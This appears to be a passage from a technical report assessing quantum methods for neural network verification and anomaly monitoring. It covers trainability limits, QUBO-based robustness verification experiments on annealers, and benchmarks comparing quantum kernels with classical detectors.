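A warm start avoids random angles by beginning near a good solution, where the slopes are large enough to measure. Cerezo and colleagues' argument relies on a proof that there is no plateau, so it doesn't cover starting points that work well in practice but lack such a proof. They expect that classical computers can simulate many of these cases too. Classical computers can often simulate small patches of the landscape around a minimum, although a quantum computer may have to run the circuit to gather the data for the simulation. Training could also move the angles out of the region where the simulation is accurate. This did not happen with quantum convolutional networks in standard tests, but nobody has ruled it out in general.

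Some trainable circuits are almost certainly hard to simulate. Cerezo and colleagues built one whose simulation would break a cryptographic assumption. It avoids the plateau because, like Shor's algorithm, it moves its amplitudes through an exponentially large space in a controlled way. The review *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) considers such constructions of no practical use for machine learning. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* gives a less artificial example, where the variance shrinks only polynomially although the state spreads over exponentially large spaces. This rules out the simplest reason a trainable circuit would be simulable, but the paper does not claim a quantum advantage.

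Quantum hardware could also be useful after classical training. A classical computer can often calculate the averages needed for training but not draw samples from the trained circuit, because sampling requires the full probability distribution over measurement results. Cerezo and colleagues suggest training such circuits classically and then running them on a quantum computer, for example to generate data or search for solutions to optimisation problems. Even where classical simulation takes polynomial time, the polynomial may be large enough for the quantum computer to be faster.

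### Quantum kernels

Quantum kernel methods don't train the circuit. As in the discrete-logarithm task described earlier, a fixed circuit encodes the data, and a classical algorithm learns from a table of similarities between the resulting states. This learning step has no plateaus or bad local minima. But *Exponential concentration in quantum kernel methods* (Thanasilp et al., 2022) shows that the similarities can become indistinguishable as the number of qubits grows.

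If the encoding rotates one qubit per feature, the similarity of two points is the product of cos²(Δ/2) over all features, where Δ is the difference between the points in that feature. When the differences are spread evenly around the circle, each factor averages ½. With 50 features, the average similarity is 2⁻⁵⁰, and an estimate from a million runs will almost certainly be exactly 0. The table of similarities then has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. An anomaly detector trained on this table would score every new point, normal or not, as completely unlike the training data, and collecting more training data wouldn't help.

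The causes match those of barren plateaus. *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* lists flexible encodings, entanglement, hardware noise and measurements that involve all the qubits.

Making the angles smaller prevents concentration in this example: dividing every feature by 10 raises a typical similarity to about 0.66. However, the product of cosines is then almost exactly exp(−‖x − x′‖²/400), a Gaussian kernel, which classical machine learning has used for decades. A classical computer could also calculate the original product by evaluating 50 cosines, so this encoding never needed quantum hardware.

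Researchers are studying more elaborate remedies. *Local and Multi-Scale Strategies to Mitigate Exponential Concentration in Quantum Kernels* (2026) compares small groups of qubits instead of whole states. *Concentration-Free Quantum Kernel Learning in the Rydberg Blockade* (2025) proposes a kernel based on the physics of interacting atoms, and the review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) describes kernels built around a symmetry of the data. Avoiding concentration only makes a kernel measurable, and each of these kernels would still have to outperform those that a classical computer can calculate. Under its cryptographic assumption, the discrete-logarithm kernel of Liu, Arunachalam and Temme avoids concentration and outperforms classical kernels, because its encoding matches a structure they built into the data.

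### A trained quantum monitor

A monitor that reads 4,096 activations could store them in the amplitudes of 12 qubits. A plateau would not prevent training at that size, since about 4,000 runs are enough to detect a slope. However, a classical computer can easily simulate 12 qubits. Suppose the circuit has 1,000 adjustable angles. At 10,000 runs per average and a million runs per second, the parameter-shift rule takes 20 seconds to compute the gradient for one activation vector, even if loading the vector takes no time. A simulation updates 4,096 amplitudes about 1,000 times, which takes several million multiplications. Backpropagation through the simulation computes all 1,000 slopes with a few times as much work, which a graphics chip can do in milliseconds.

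Each activation could instead have its own qubit. A deep, flexible circuit on 4,096 qubits would have a barren plateau too severe for training. A shallow or highly structured circuit could be trainable, but it would probably belong to a family that a classical computer can simulate, and the input would be simple enough that the simulation would need no quantum measurements. Training the circuit classically and then running it on quantum hardware would also gain little, because an anomaly score is an average that the simulation used for training already computes.

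For a quantum monitor to be worthwhile, its circuit would need a structure that makes it trainable, hard to simulate classically, and suited to how activations behave when a network misbehaves. Nobody has identified such a structure. A designer with a candidate circuit can first try to reproduce its scores classically with Pauli propagation. If that works, the simulation can serve as the monitor. Rudolph and colleagues similarly suggest using simulated quantum convolutional networks as classical models.

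## Experiments that give verification to quantum optimisers

Quantum annealers are built only to search for the bit values that minimise a quadratic function. Gate-based quantum computers can attempt this with a variational circuit. Verification problems can be written in this form, so researchers have tried small examples on both kinds of machine. Unlike the quantum tree search described earlier, these methods have no proven speedup for verification, so researchers can only find out whether they help by experiment.

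### Writing verification as a problem over bits

The annealer's input format is called QUBO, for quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation. A QUBO is a sum of terms, each a chosen coefficient times one bit or a product of two bits. "Unconstrained" means that the user can't impose rules on the bits and has to turn each rule into a penalty instead. For example, adding 3w + xy − 2xw − 2yw to the formula pushes the bit w to equal "x and y", because this penalty is 0 when the rule holds and at least 1 when it doesn't.

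An annealer represents each bit with one or more qubits. It starts the qubits in the lowest-energy state of a simple system and slowly changes the system until its energy matches the QUBO formula. Ideally the qubits end in the lowest-energy state of the new system, which is the solution. In practice, noise and changing the system too quickly often leave them in a state that is good but not optimal, so users repeat the run many times and keep the best result. Gate-based machines can use the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), a variational circuit that alternates between an operation set by the formula and one that mixes the bit strings.

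Franco and colleagues begin with a mixed-integer program, a standard classical formulation in which some variables are real numbers and others are bits. Each unstable neuron gets a bit y, which is 1 if the neuron is on. In the small network from the start, where z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, each hidden neuron has to satisfy

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ 2y and h ≤ z + 2(1 − y).

These rules force h to be 0 when y is 0 and to equal z when y is 1. The program then minimises class A's margin, 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, over all inputs in the box and all settings of the bits.

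HQ-CRAN, an algorithm by Franco and colleagues, leaves the real numbers in the program to a classical computer. This avoids most of the encoding needed to turn the whole program into a QUBO, in which every real number would need its own string of bits.

### How the two computers share the work

HQ-CRAN uses Benders decomposition, a classical method from the 1960s. A "master" problem chooses which neurons are on. A classical computer then solves a linear program to find the smallest margin for that choice. The linear program also produces a cut, which is a lower bound on the margin that holds for every choice of bits. On the small network it could go like this:

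1. Start with both neurons off. The linear program finds a margin of 2.5. Since h₁ ≤ 2y₁ and h₂ ≤ 2y₂, it also gives the cut "margin ≥ 2.5 − 2y₁ − 2y₂".
2. The master looks for the bits that make this bound lowest. They are y₁ = y₂ = 1, where the bound is −1.5.
3. With both neurons on, the linear program finds a margin of 0.5. The other upper limits on h₁ and h₂ give the cut "margin ≥ 2y₁ + 2y₂ − 3.5".
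4. The master now has to respect both cuts. The lowest bound it can reach is 0.5, which equals the margin found in step 3. The smallest margin is therefore exactly 0.5, and the network is robust.

This took two linear programs instead of the four needed to check every case. On larger networks, some on-off patterns are impossible for any input in the box. For such a pattern, the linear program returns a different kind of cut, which rules it out.

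The master problem is the hard part, because solving it means searching all the on-off patterns, and HQ-CRAN gives it to the quantum computer. To make it a QUBO, Franco and colleagues write the bound η as a binary number. For each cut they add a slack variable, a non-negative number that makes up the difference between η and the cut and needs bits of its own. They then penalise the square of any remaining mismatch.

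This overhead is large. With the step sizes that Franco and colleagues used on hardware (0.01 for η and 0.1 for the slacks), their formulas give 11 bits for η in the small network and 8 for each cut. After two cuts, the QUBO has 29 bits, only 2 of which describe neurons.

### Soundness with few qubits

When there are too few qubits, HQ-CRAN can keep only the most recent cuts. This doesn't produce false proofs as long as the master finds the true minimum, because removing a cut can only lower the bound. With the first cut alone, the bound in the example is −1.5, so the right answer is "unknown". The penalties also lower the bound. If c is the value of the only active cut, minimising η + (c − η)² gives η = c − ½.

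The argument fails if the optimiser does not find the minimum. Suppose we lower A's score from 2.5 to 1.9, so that the smallest margin is −0.1 and the network is not robust. The first cut becomes 1.9 − 2y₁ − 2y₂. If an annealer wrongly reports that "both off" is the best setting, the bound appears to be 1.9, and an engineer who trusted it would certify a network that has a counterexample. Franco and colleagues therefore prove soundness for an ideal, simulated optimiser and hope that better hardware and error correction will bring real devices up to that standard.

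A safer design would use the annealer only to propose patterns. The cuts are valid whichever pattern prompted them, so a poor proposal only wastes time. As with Grover's search, a counterexample found this way is easy to confirm. But proving robustness still requires an exact solver to establish that no pattern has a negative bound. The quantum computer would then speed up the search for cuts, while a classical machine would still have to solve the hard combinatorial problem in the final proof.

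### What happened on the hardware

Franco and colleagues tested two networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images. Each had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The network with ordinary training classified 95.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.7% for the one with adversarial training. The perturbations ranged from 1 to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

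HQ-CRAN first ran entirely on a classical computer, with the commercial solver CPLEX handling both parts. For the ordinary network and 8 levels, it certified 73 of 100 images in an average of 9.4 seconds. Solving the original mixed-integer program directly certified 80 in 0.14 seconds. An incomplete method took 0.006 seconds but certified only 24. Splitting the problem therefore made verification about 67 times slower for this network, and a quantum optimiser would have to make up that slowdown before it could be faster than solving the original program directly.

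The quantum annealer was a D-Wave Advantage with 5,760 qubits. Each qubit connects to only about 15 others, but the squared penalties link almost every bit to every other. The usual solution is to represent each bit with a chain of qubits, strongly coupled so that they agree. With these chains, the machine could hold at most 177 fully connected bits. In simulation, the baseline algorithm, which kept every cut, needed an average of 214 bits for the ordinary network at 8 levels. The improved version, which kept five cuts and chose stronger ones, needed 100.

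The next table gives the improved version's results on the adversarially trained network. A solution counts as correct if its value is no higher than the true smallest margin, as a certificate requires. Simulated annealing is a classical algorithm that solves the same QUBO.

| Brightness levels | Correct, simulated annealing | Correct, D-Wave | Average bits, D-Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 73% | 37 |
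| 2 | 91% | 50% | 46 |
| 4 | 67% | 34% | 59 |
| 8 | 17% | 11% | 81 |

For the ordinary network, D-Wave's share fell from 61% to 6%. Franco and colleagues attribute the decline to their limit of 15 rounds, which also held back simulated annealing. That limit can't explain why D-Wave did worse than simulated annealing on the smaller perturbations, where both had the same number of rounds. They also mention noise and the binary encoding of real numbers, in which one flipped bit can change a value greatly.

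D-Wave's Leap service did better, coming close to the optimum within six rounds on all ten images tried, at a perturbation of one level. But Leap is a hybrid that breaks up the problem with a classical search and sends only some pieces to the annealer, so the result does not show how much the quantum part contributed.

QAOA ran on IBM's 65-qubit Brooklyn machine for a single image and did not converge. The first round needed about 28 qubits and each later round needed 13 more, so a fourth round would have needed 67. Limited access to the machine also meant that the classical optimiser ran for only 10 tuning iterations instead of 100.

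The growing number of cuts helped motivate the group's next paper, *Efficient MILP Decomposition in Quantum Computing for ReLU Network Robustness* (2023). As Li and colleagues summarise it, the paper compares Benders decomposition with Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition. In the worst case, Benders needs a very large number of cuts, and each adds its own slack bits to the master problem. Dantzig–Wolfe instead builds up a list of candidate solutions. In each round, a linear program finds the best weighted mixture of the candidates so far, and the binary optimiser supplies just one more, so its problem need not grow. However, a mixture of on-off patterns may correspond to no real input, so the resulting bound can be too loose to decide whether the network is robust without further branching.

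### Fewer bits and stronger cuts

Li and colleagues used the same approach in 2026. They reported that their version needs half as many binary variables and that its solver is up to 13.41 times faster. Most of them work at Beijing QBoson Quantum Technology, a company that makes coherent Ising machines, which are optical devices for solving QUBOs. An earlier version of the paper had "Quantum Optimization" in its title, which the current version replaces with "Ising Solvers". The change makes sense because neither improvement came from quantum hardware.

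The halving comes from how the program records which piece of an activation function a neuron is on. A one-hot encoding uses one bit per piece and sets only the current piece's bit to 1. Li and colleagues number the pieces in binary, so κ pieces need only log₂ κ bits, rounded up. A ReLU has two pieces, off and on. Their MNIST network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and its 96 ReLUs take 192 bits in one-hot encoding and 96 in binary. But Franco and colleagues already used one bit per ReLU in 2022, so for ReLU networks the saving is only relative to the wasteful one-hot encoding.

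The encoding is more useful for smooth activations such as the sigmoid. Li and colleagues enclose the curve between an upper and a lower staircase, and the solver has to record which step each neuron is on. With 64 steps, their encoding reduces 3,072 bits to 288, but the classical computer has to handle 3,184 real variables instead of 112. More steps make the enclosure tighter, and in their tests the share of images with a definite answer approached 100%.

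The speedup comes from using the small conflicts between neuron signs, mentioned earlier, as cuts. Suppose a network has one input, x, and an impossible on-off pattern requires x > 3, x < 5, x > 2 and x < 1. Two of these conditions, x > 3 and x < 1, already contradict each other, so the solver can exclude every pattern that contains both. Helly's theorem generalises this: in n dimensions, if a finite list of such conditions has no solution, then some n + 1 of them have none. (In deeper layers the conditions also depend on which earlier neurons are on, so the cut applies only to patterns that share those states.)

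The 13.41 times speedup that Li and colleagues list under "MNIST benchmarks" in their abstract comes from a much smaller network that detects forged banknotes. It has 4 inputs and three hidden layers of 8 neurons, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, on-off patterns. A conflict in one layer involves at most 5 neurons, so a single cut removes at least 2¹⁹ patterns, about half a million, if the conflict doesn't depend on earlier layers. At the largest perturbation, the new cuts reduced the average number of master problems per banknote from 1,578 to 230 and the average time from 20.6 seconds to 1.4. The speedup is the ratio of the average times summed over all six perturbation sizes, which are 40.8 seconds with the old cuts and 3.04 with the new ones.

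The baseline was Benders decomposition with standard cuts. The classical solver Gurobi solved the master problems in both cases, so the gain comes from classical mathematics. The gain is also likely to be smaller on images, because Helly's theorem no longer guarantees short cuts. With 784 inputs, the theorem's limit on the size of a conflict is 785 conditions, far more than the 96 neurons in the MNIST network. Short conflicts may still occur, but the experiment doesn't test this.

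Li and colleagues also describe ways to shrink the problem before it reaches the optimiser. One is to verify a pruned copy of the network, with some weights removed. If no output of the copy differs from the original's by more than 0.1 anywhere in the box, a margin above 0.2 on the copy proves that the original is robust. Another is to bound the early layers classically and give the optimiser only the later ones. Both methods keep the proofs valid, but they return "unknown" for some robust inputs.

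### Tests on a coherent Ising machine

Li and colleagues used the optical machine only in an experiment with a shallow network on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. They encoded the entire verification problem, including its real numbers, as one QUBO. Even for this tiny network, the ReLU version needed an average of 198 to 338 bits, depending on the size of the perturbation.

| Method, ReLU network | Time per flower |
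|---|---|
| Gurobi on the mixed-integer program | 0.3 to 0.5 ms |
| Coherent Ising machine on the QUBO | 2.5 to 12 ms |
| Gurobi on the QUBO | 1.1 s at the smallest perturbation, then mostly over the 5 s limit |

Gurobi solved the original problem 5 to 33 times faster than the Ising machine solved the QUBO version, even though the machine's times include only the period in which its light pulses evolve. The Ising machine was hundreds of times faster when Gurobi also had to solve the QUBO. But nobody would convert the problem to a QUBO to solve it on a classical computer, since the conversion replaces a few real variables and linear constraints with hundreds of densely linked bits.

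The machine's answers were nearly all correct. For the ReLU network, it found a counterexample for exactly the flowers that have one, at every perturbation size. For a sigmoid network, it found 52 counterexamples at one perturbation size, where the exact solver found 53. An engineer who took the lack of a counterexample as proof of robustness would wrongly certify the missed flower. Li and colleagues allow for this in their theory, where a QUBO with finite precision is equivalent to the original problem only if the penalties are large enough, the rounding loses nothing that matters, and the solver finds the global minimum.

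### Binary neural networks

Binary neural networks need many fewer bits to encode than networks with real-valued weights and activations, because theirs take only two values. In *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026) wrote the search for an adversarial example as a QUBO. They solved instances with three classical methods (Gurobi, simulated annealing and the free energy machine) and found that the results correctly separated robust cases from non-robust ones.

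Singh and colleagues also compared two special-purpose machines, D-Wave's quantum annealer and Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, which is an ordinary digital chip that imitates annealing. The Fujitsu chip was more accurate and more efficient, which they link to its full connectivity. They expect better connections and less noise to narrow the gap between annealing hardware and the best software.

In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the same two-step conversion for another classical design, a chip that does the annealing inside its memory. QUBO formulations can also run on classical hardware, and work on them may end up helping classical accelerators more than quantum ones.

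### Comparison with the best classical verifiers

None of these experiments included a leading neural network verifier. Franco and colleagues left out tools that run on GPUs because they expected their proof of concept to be slower than even the simple baselines. The 2026 verification competition shows how large the gap is between these experiments and leading verifiers. The competition times in the table are limits per problem, so actual solving times may be much shorter.

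| Source | Network | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Gurobi as master | banknotes | 24 hidden neurons | 1.4 s at the largest perturbation |
| Franco and colleagues, CPLEX as master | MNIST | 40 hidden neurons | 1.1 to 9.4 s at 8 levels |
| Competition | sentence classifier | 128 hidden neurons | limit 20 s |
| Competition | aircraft collision avoidance | 300 hidden neurons | limit 116 s |
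| Competition | MNIST and other images | 1,750 hidden neurons | limit 30 s on average |
| Competition | CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | limit 100 s |

α,β-CROWN failed on only 209 problems in the whole main track, so it must have settled at least 871 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier problems within their 20-second limit, on a machine with one mid-range graphics chip.

Classical verifiers already use the ideas behind the hybrid methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver on some smaller networks after tightening the bounds on each neuron, and it uses cuts to improve its bounds on larger ones. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, learns from conflicts between neuron states, much as Li and colleagues' method does. A fair test of that method's new cuts would compare them with these tools instead of textbook Benders decomposition.

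Tighter bounds would help a quantum verifier too. Franco and colleagues bounded each neuron with interval arithmetic, the simplest method, which tends to leave many neurons unstable. The QUBO would have one fewer bit for each neuron that a better classical method showed to be stable. But tighter bounds also make the problem easier for the classical solver, often so much that no search remains.

The competition's scoring also shows that an optimiser that is only usually right is poorly suited to verification. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool needs 15 correct answers to make up for each mistake. The organisers check every counterexample by running the network on it. They can't check a claim of robustness this way, and can refute it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

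A quantum optimiser would fit most naturally where α,β-CROWN now calls a mixed-integer solver, on the small, hard part of the problem that remains after classical bounding. It would be worth using there only if it were faster than Gurobi on the original mixed-integer program, counting the time for conversion and the final proof. The closest test so far is the Iris experiment, where Gurobi needed only 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds per flower.

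## Experiments with quantum anomaly detectors

Researchers have tested quantum anomaly detectors on particle collisions, card fraud and network attacks. Most of them use a quantum kernel, which compares data points by the similarity of their quantum encodings. In most of the tests, a classical computer simulated the quantum circuit that encodes the data. Such a test can show whether the kernel is good at spotting anomalies, but not whether running it requires a quantum computer.

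### Proton collisions

The best-documented positive result is from *Quantum anomaly detection in the latent space of proton collision events* (Belis, Woźniak and colleagues, 2023). They looked for signs of new particles in simulated data from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The normal events were common collisions that produce two jets, or sprays of particles. The anomalies were events with hypothetical heavy particles (a new scalar boson and two kinds of graviton).

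Each jet consists of up to 100 particles, each described by three numbers, which is too much data for a small quantum circuit. A classical autoencoder therefore first reduced each jet to between 4 and 24 numbers. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. The circuit stored two numbers per qubit, so a pair of jets with 8 numbers each needed 8 qubits. Belis and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine on 600 normal events and tested it on 100,000 events, half of them anomalous. The table gives the share of normal events that raised a false alarm when the threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the anomalies.

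| Numbers per jet (and qubits) | Quantum kernel, simulated | Gaussian kernel, classical |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 19% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| 16 | 2.4% | 13% |
| 24 | 2.0% | 29% |

Between 8 and 24 qubits, the gap grew mainly because the classical detector got worse, while the quantum detector improved only slightly. A Gaussian kernel has a width, which sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar, and a good width usually increases with the number of features. Belis and colleagues tried four classical kernels but describe no tuning of the Gaussian's width. The width can be set from normal data alone, for example from the typical distance between two points. This avoids tuning on anomalies, which they had good reason not to do, since a detector tuned to one hypothetical particle might miss others.

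More training data narrowed the gap. With 8 qubits and 6,000 training events, the false-alarm rates were 2.2% and 4.5%, a ratio of about 2 instead of 3.3.

When Belis and colleagues removed the entangling gates, the quantum detector became much worse at every size, so they concluded that entanglement was crucial to its performance. However, removing the gates can also change how quickly similarity falls with distance. A fair test would rescale the inputs to correct for this, and they don't mention doing so.

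They also ran the 8-qubit detector on an IBM quantum computer, with 100 training events and 100 test events. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal event (0.5 is guessing). The hardware reached 0.997 and the classical kernel 0.998, so the task was too easy to show which was better. A version with a shorter circuit reached only 0.844. In simulation, the quantum kernel still outperformed the classical one when the similarities had random errors of about 0.001, but not consistently when the errors reached 0.01. Measuring a similarity of 0.5 to within 0.001 takes about 250,000 runs of the circuit, and the hardware test used 10,000 for each pair of events.

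Belis and colleagues suggested trying tensor networks, a classical method, on the same problem. Two members of the team later did so in *Tensor Network for Anomaly Detection in the Latent Space* (Puljak, Pierini and Garcia-Saez, 2025), which estimates how probable an event is by multiplying together a chain of small tables of numbers. For the scalar boson, the tensor network's false-alarm rates were 2.1%, 1.1% and 10% with 4, 8 and 16 numbers per jet, which were lower than the quantum kernel's at the two smaller sizes and higher at 16. For the graviton that was hardest to detect, the tensor network had an AUC of 0.69 and the quantum kernel 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

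The tensor network was trained on 100,000 events and the quantum kernel on only 600, so the comparison does not show which is better with equal data. But the tensor network's ability to use more data is a practical advantage, because training a kernel on 100,000 events requires computing the similarity of about 5 billion pairs.

Quantum autoencoders are an alternative to kernels. A variational circuit learns to compress normal data into fewer qubits, and a point that compresses badly counts as an anomaly. Ngairangbam and colleagues tried this on collider data in 2022. Belis and colleagues say that earlier studies on collider data and standard datasets, including this one, generally found that classical methods did better or that there was no significant difference.

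### Fraud and network intrusion

Kyriienko and Magnusson (2022), in *Unsupervised quantum machine learning for fraud detection*, used one-class support vector machines with quantum kernels to detect credit card fraud. They encoded one feature per qubit and simulated up to 20 qubits. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real frauds, averaged over different alarm thresholds. This measure suits fraud detection because almost all transactions are honest. The quantum kernels did better as the number of features grew, and at 20 qubits they beat the equivalent classical method by 15%.

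A state of 20 qubits has about a million amplitudes, which is few enough for a laptop to simulate, so a bank could run this detector without quantum hardware. It would need a quantum computer only if the detector's lead continued at sizes that classical computers can't simulate.

*Cyber Threat Detection Enabled by Quantum Computing* (2025) describes a classifier tested on IBM hardware with two public datasets, NSL-KDD (network intrusions) and Ling-Spam (spam). A trained neural network first reduces each item to 4 to 8 numbers. A quantum kernel then compares the item with a small reference set of, for example, 64 items. The classifier learns from labelled examples of both classes, so it is not designed to catch unfamiliar attacks. If the neural network was also trained on those labels, it may separate attacks from normal traffic before the quantum circuit receives any data.

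Companies are also exploring such detectors. In *Pareto-optimal quantum kernel selection for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026), the quantum technology firms Multiverse Computing and IQM studied public data on malware traffic as part of a collaboration led by a think tank at the insurer Allianz. They describe the work as exploratory and say it implies no decision to deploy anything.

### The 2024 benchmark

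In each of these tests, designers evaluated their own detector on one problem. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), who worked at the quantum computing company Xanadu, instead compared many quantum models on many problems in *Better than classical?*. Their tasks were ordinary classification with two labelled classes, but several of the models used the same kinds of kernel and variational circuit as the anomaly detectors.

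They narrowed 3,500 papers down to 29 influential and suitable ones, drew 15 at random, and implemented 12 models from the 11 papers that proved workable. They used six procedures to generate 160 datasets, including points on either side of a plane and shrunken images of handwritten digits. For every model, they tried each combination of settings on a grid and kept the one that did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. The largest circuit they simulated had 18 qubits.

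The classical baselines were a small neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a simple image network. Each ranked higher overall than all the quantum models of its type, although none of the three was state of the art.

Bowles and colleagues also tested models without entanglement, which a classical computer can simulate at any size because it can treat each qubit separately. Among the kernel methods, an unentangled kernel came second to the classical one. The exceptions were two models that became less accurate without their entangling gates: one that feeds the data into the circuit repeatedly and, to some extent, a quantum Boltzmann machine. Bowles and colleagues left open whether a better unentangled design could make up the loss.

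These results contrast sharply with the published literature. Bowles and colleagues found 55 relevant papers whose title or abstract contained "quantum machine learning" and "outperform". About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it did not. Selective reporting could produce this imbalance without any dishonesty. Suppose classical models average 65% accuracy and quantum models 55%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each researcher tries 20 quantum models and publishes the best, the published quantum models average 74%.

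### Later benchmarks

Later benchmarks have mostly produced similar results. Kakavand, Strohmeyer and Schlotter (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data*, ran 970 experiments on nine datasets. One of their four quantum encodings came from earlier work by Belis on classifying particle collisions. None of 29 comparisons between quantum and classical kernels showed a statistically significant difference. Similarities measured on an IBM machine closely matched the simulated ones, so hardware noise does not explain the lack of a quantum advantage.

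A large difference may not be statistically significant if the test is too small. Siraj B, Habib and Ruban S (2026) therefore tested whether the methods were equivalent in *Matched but Not Better*. They reduced six clinical datasets to four numbers per patient and gave every model the same numbers. On average, the simulated quantum kernel's AUC was 0.006 below that of a tuned Gaussian kernel, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.017 below to 0.004 above. An unentangled kernel did just as well as the entangled one.

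Bhalgami (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Quantum Kernel Methods for Classification*, found no significant difference between quantum and classical methods on four real datasets. On artificial data whose labels came from the quantum encoding itself, the best quantum kernel was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the best classical method, which shows that the experiment could detect an advantage where one existed. On two other kinds of artificial data, the best quantum kernel was 0.2 and 2.6 points less accurate.

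In *Support Vector Machine with a Scalable Quantum Kernel*, Agnihotri, Krebsbach and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 27 qubits with a kernel designed to avoid exponential concentration. This kernel consistently beat the Gaussian kernel on data generated by quantum circuits. In *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models and found no overall quantum lead in prediction or training time, though they considered quantum models promising for controlling false positives.

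*Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports the opposite result on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a quantum lead that grows with the number of features or samples. The strength of the classical baseline matters here, and Bowles and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that a sensibly designed classical network gets about 0.6% of the full images wrong. Shrinking the images also changes the task, because at 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images appear in the training set.

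### How tuning and compression affect the scores

Before encoding a data point, the user multiplies its features by a number called the bandwidth, which plays much the same role as the width of a Gaussian kernel. In Bhalgami's tests on real data, tuning the bandwidth raised the quantum kernel's accuracy from 61.7% to 95.6%, a far larger change than any difference between quantum and classical methods. Siraj B and colleagues found that the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.99 with tuning and between 0.48 and 0.59 without it. A researcher who tunes only one of the two methods can therefore make that method look better. *Quantum Kernel Methods under Scrutiny* (Schnabel and Roth, 2024) also examined how much such settings matter, using 64 datasets.

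Tuning often selects a small bandwidth, which makes the similarities hard to measure. With the encoding described earlier, which uses one rotation per feature, and a bandwidth of 0.05, two points that differ by 1 in each of four features have a similarity of 0.9975. If they differ by 1.5, it is 0.9944. With 1,024 runs, the random error is about 0.002, or two-thirds of the difference between those values. Siraj B and colleagues found that 1% gate noise changed the AUC by at most 0.007, but that adding the error from 1,024 runs lowered it by 0.054 on average. A simulation that calculates the similarities exactly does not show this loss.

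Small test sets are another weakness. With 50 anomalies and 50 normal points, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than most of the differences in these benchmarks. With 5,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.003.

Classical compression makes it harder to tell what the quantum part contributes. In the tests by Bowles and colleagues, the best quantum neural network had classical layers before and after its circuit. It performed much like an ordinary neural network, and removing the circuit's entanglement did not make it perform worse. Compression can also weaken the classical models used for comparison, which don't need it. When Siraj B and colleagues let the classical models use all the original features, the models' AUC rose by 0.002 to 0.046, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

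### The closest tests to monitoring

We found no published test of a quantum detector that checks a neural network's activations, unfamiliar inputs or outputs for signs of failure. Corli and colleagues, whose review covers work up to early 2024, list applications such as cybersecurity, particle physics, geophysics and audio recognition, but not monitoring neural networks.

The collider experiment comes closest to monitoring a neural network, because its quantum kernel scores activations from the middle layer of one, the autoencoder. *Quantum Machine Learning for Cybersecurity Applications* (2026) similarly uses a quantum kernel to compare the outputs of a trained neural encoder. But both use the encoder to learn about the data, while a monitor would use the activations to learn about the network. The encoders were also built to produce a few informative numbers, whereas a layer of a language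 model produces thousands that were not designed to be easy to monitor.

Researchers could turn the collider experiment into a small test of monitoring by checking whether they can predict from the middle-layer activations which events the autoencoder will reconstruct badly. The natural baseline would be the Mahalanobis distance, which Belis and colleagues did not include among their classical methods.

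Belis and colleagues also argue that collision data may suit quantum models because the collisions are quantum processes. The successes on data generated by quantum circuits are consistent with that idea. But the idea gives no reason to expect a quantum advantage on neural network activations, which come from ordinary arithmetic.

### What a convincing test would need

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a quantum kernel would help to monitor an image classifier. The engineer records activations on ordinary images, and then on images that the classifier gets wrong or that belong to none of its classes. A fair comparison, which draws on the recommendations of Bowles and colleagues, Bhalgami, and Siraj B and colleagues, would include these steps:

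1. Before running anything, choose the score and the smallest lead that would matter.
2. Give the quantum and classical detectors the same compressed activations, and let the classical ones also try the full set. The classical side should include the Mahalanobis distance and a tuned Gaussian kernel.
3. Allow every detector the same amount of tuning, and keep some kinds of failure out of the tuning so that they test for unfamiliar problems.
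4. Remove the entangling gates, tune again, and check whether the score falls.
5. Estimate the similarities from a realistic number of runs, and count all the runs.
6. Repeat the comparison on many divisions of the data, using the same divisions for every detector.
7. Add an artificial dataset on which the quantum kernel should win. If it loses there, the program probably has a bug.

If a quantum kernel passed this test in simulation, the engineer could use the simulation as the monitor. To show that quantum hardware is needed, the engineer would have to find that quantum kernels keep their lead on circuits that classical methods, including Pauli propagation and tensor networks, cannot simulate.

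## Estimates of the hardware and running time needed

Grover search and amplitude estimation reduce the number of queries, but each coherent query to a network can require millions of error-corrected gates. For the small image classifier whose running time is estimated below, one query would take more than a minute on a plausible future quantum computer, while a graphics chip runs the same network in a few billionths of a second.

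### Error correction and the price of a gate

Resource estimates usually assume that about one physical gate in a thousand fails, so an uncorrected computation with millions of gates would almost certainly go wrong. Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. The hardware repeatedly runs checks, such as whether two neighbouring qubits agree, that reveal errors without revealing the stored value. A classical program called a decoder then works out which errors most likely occurred.

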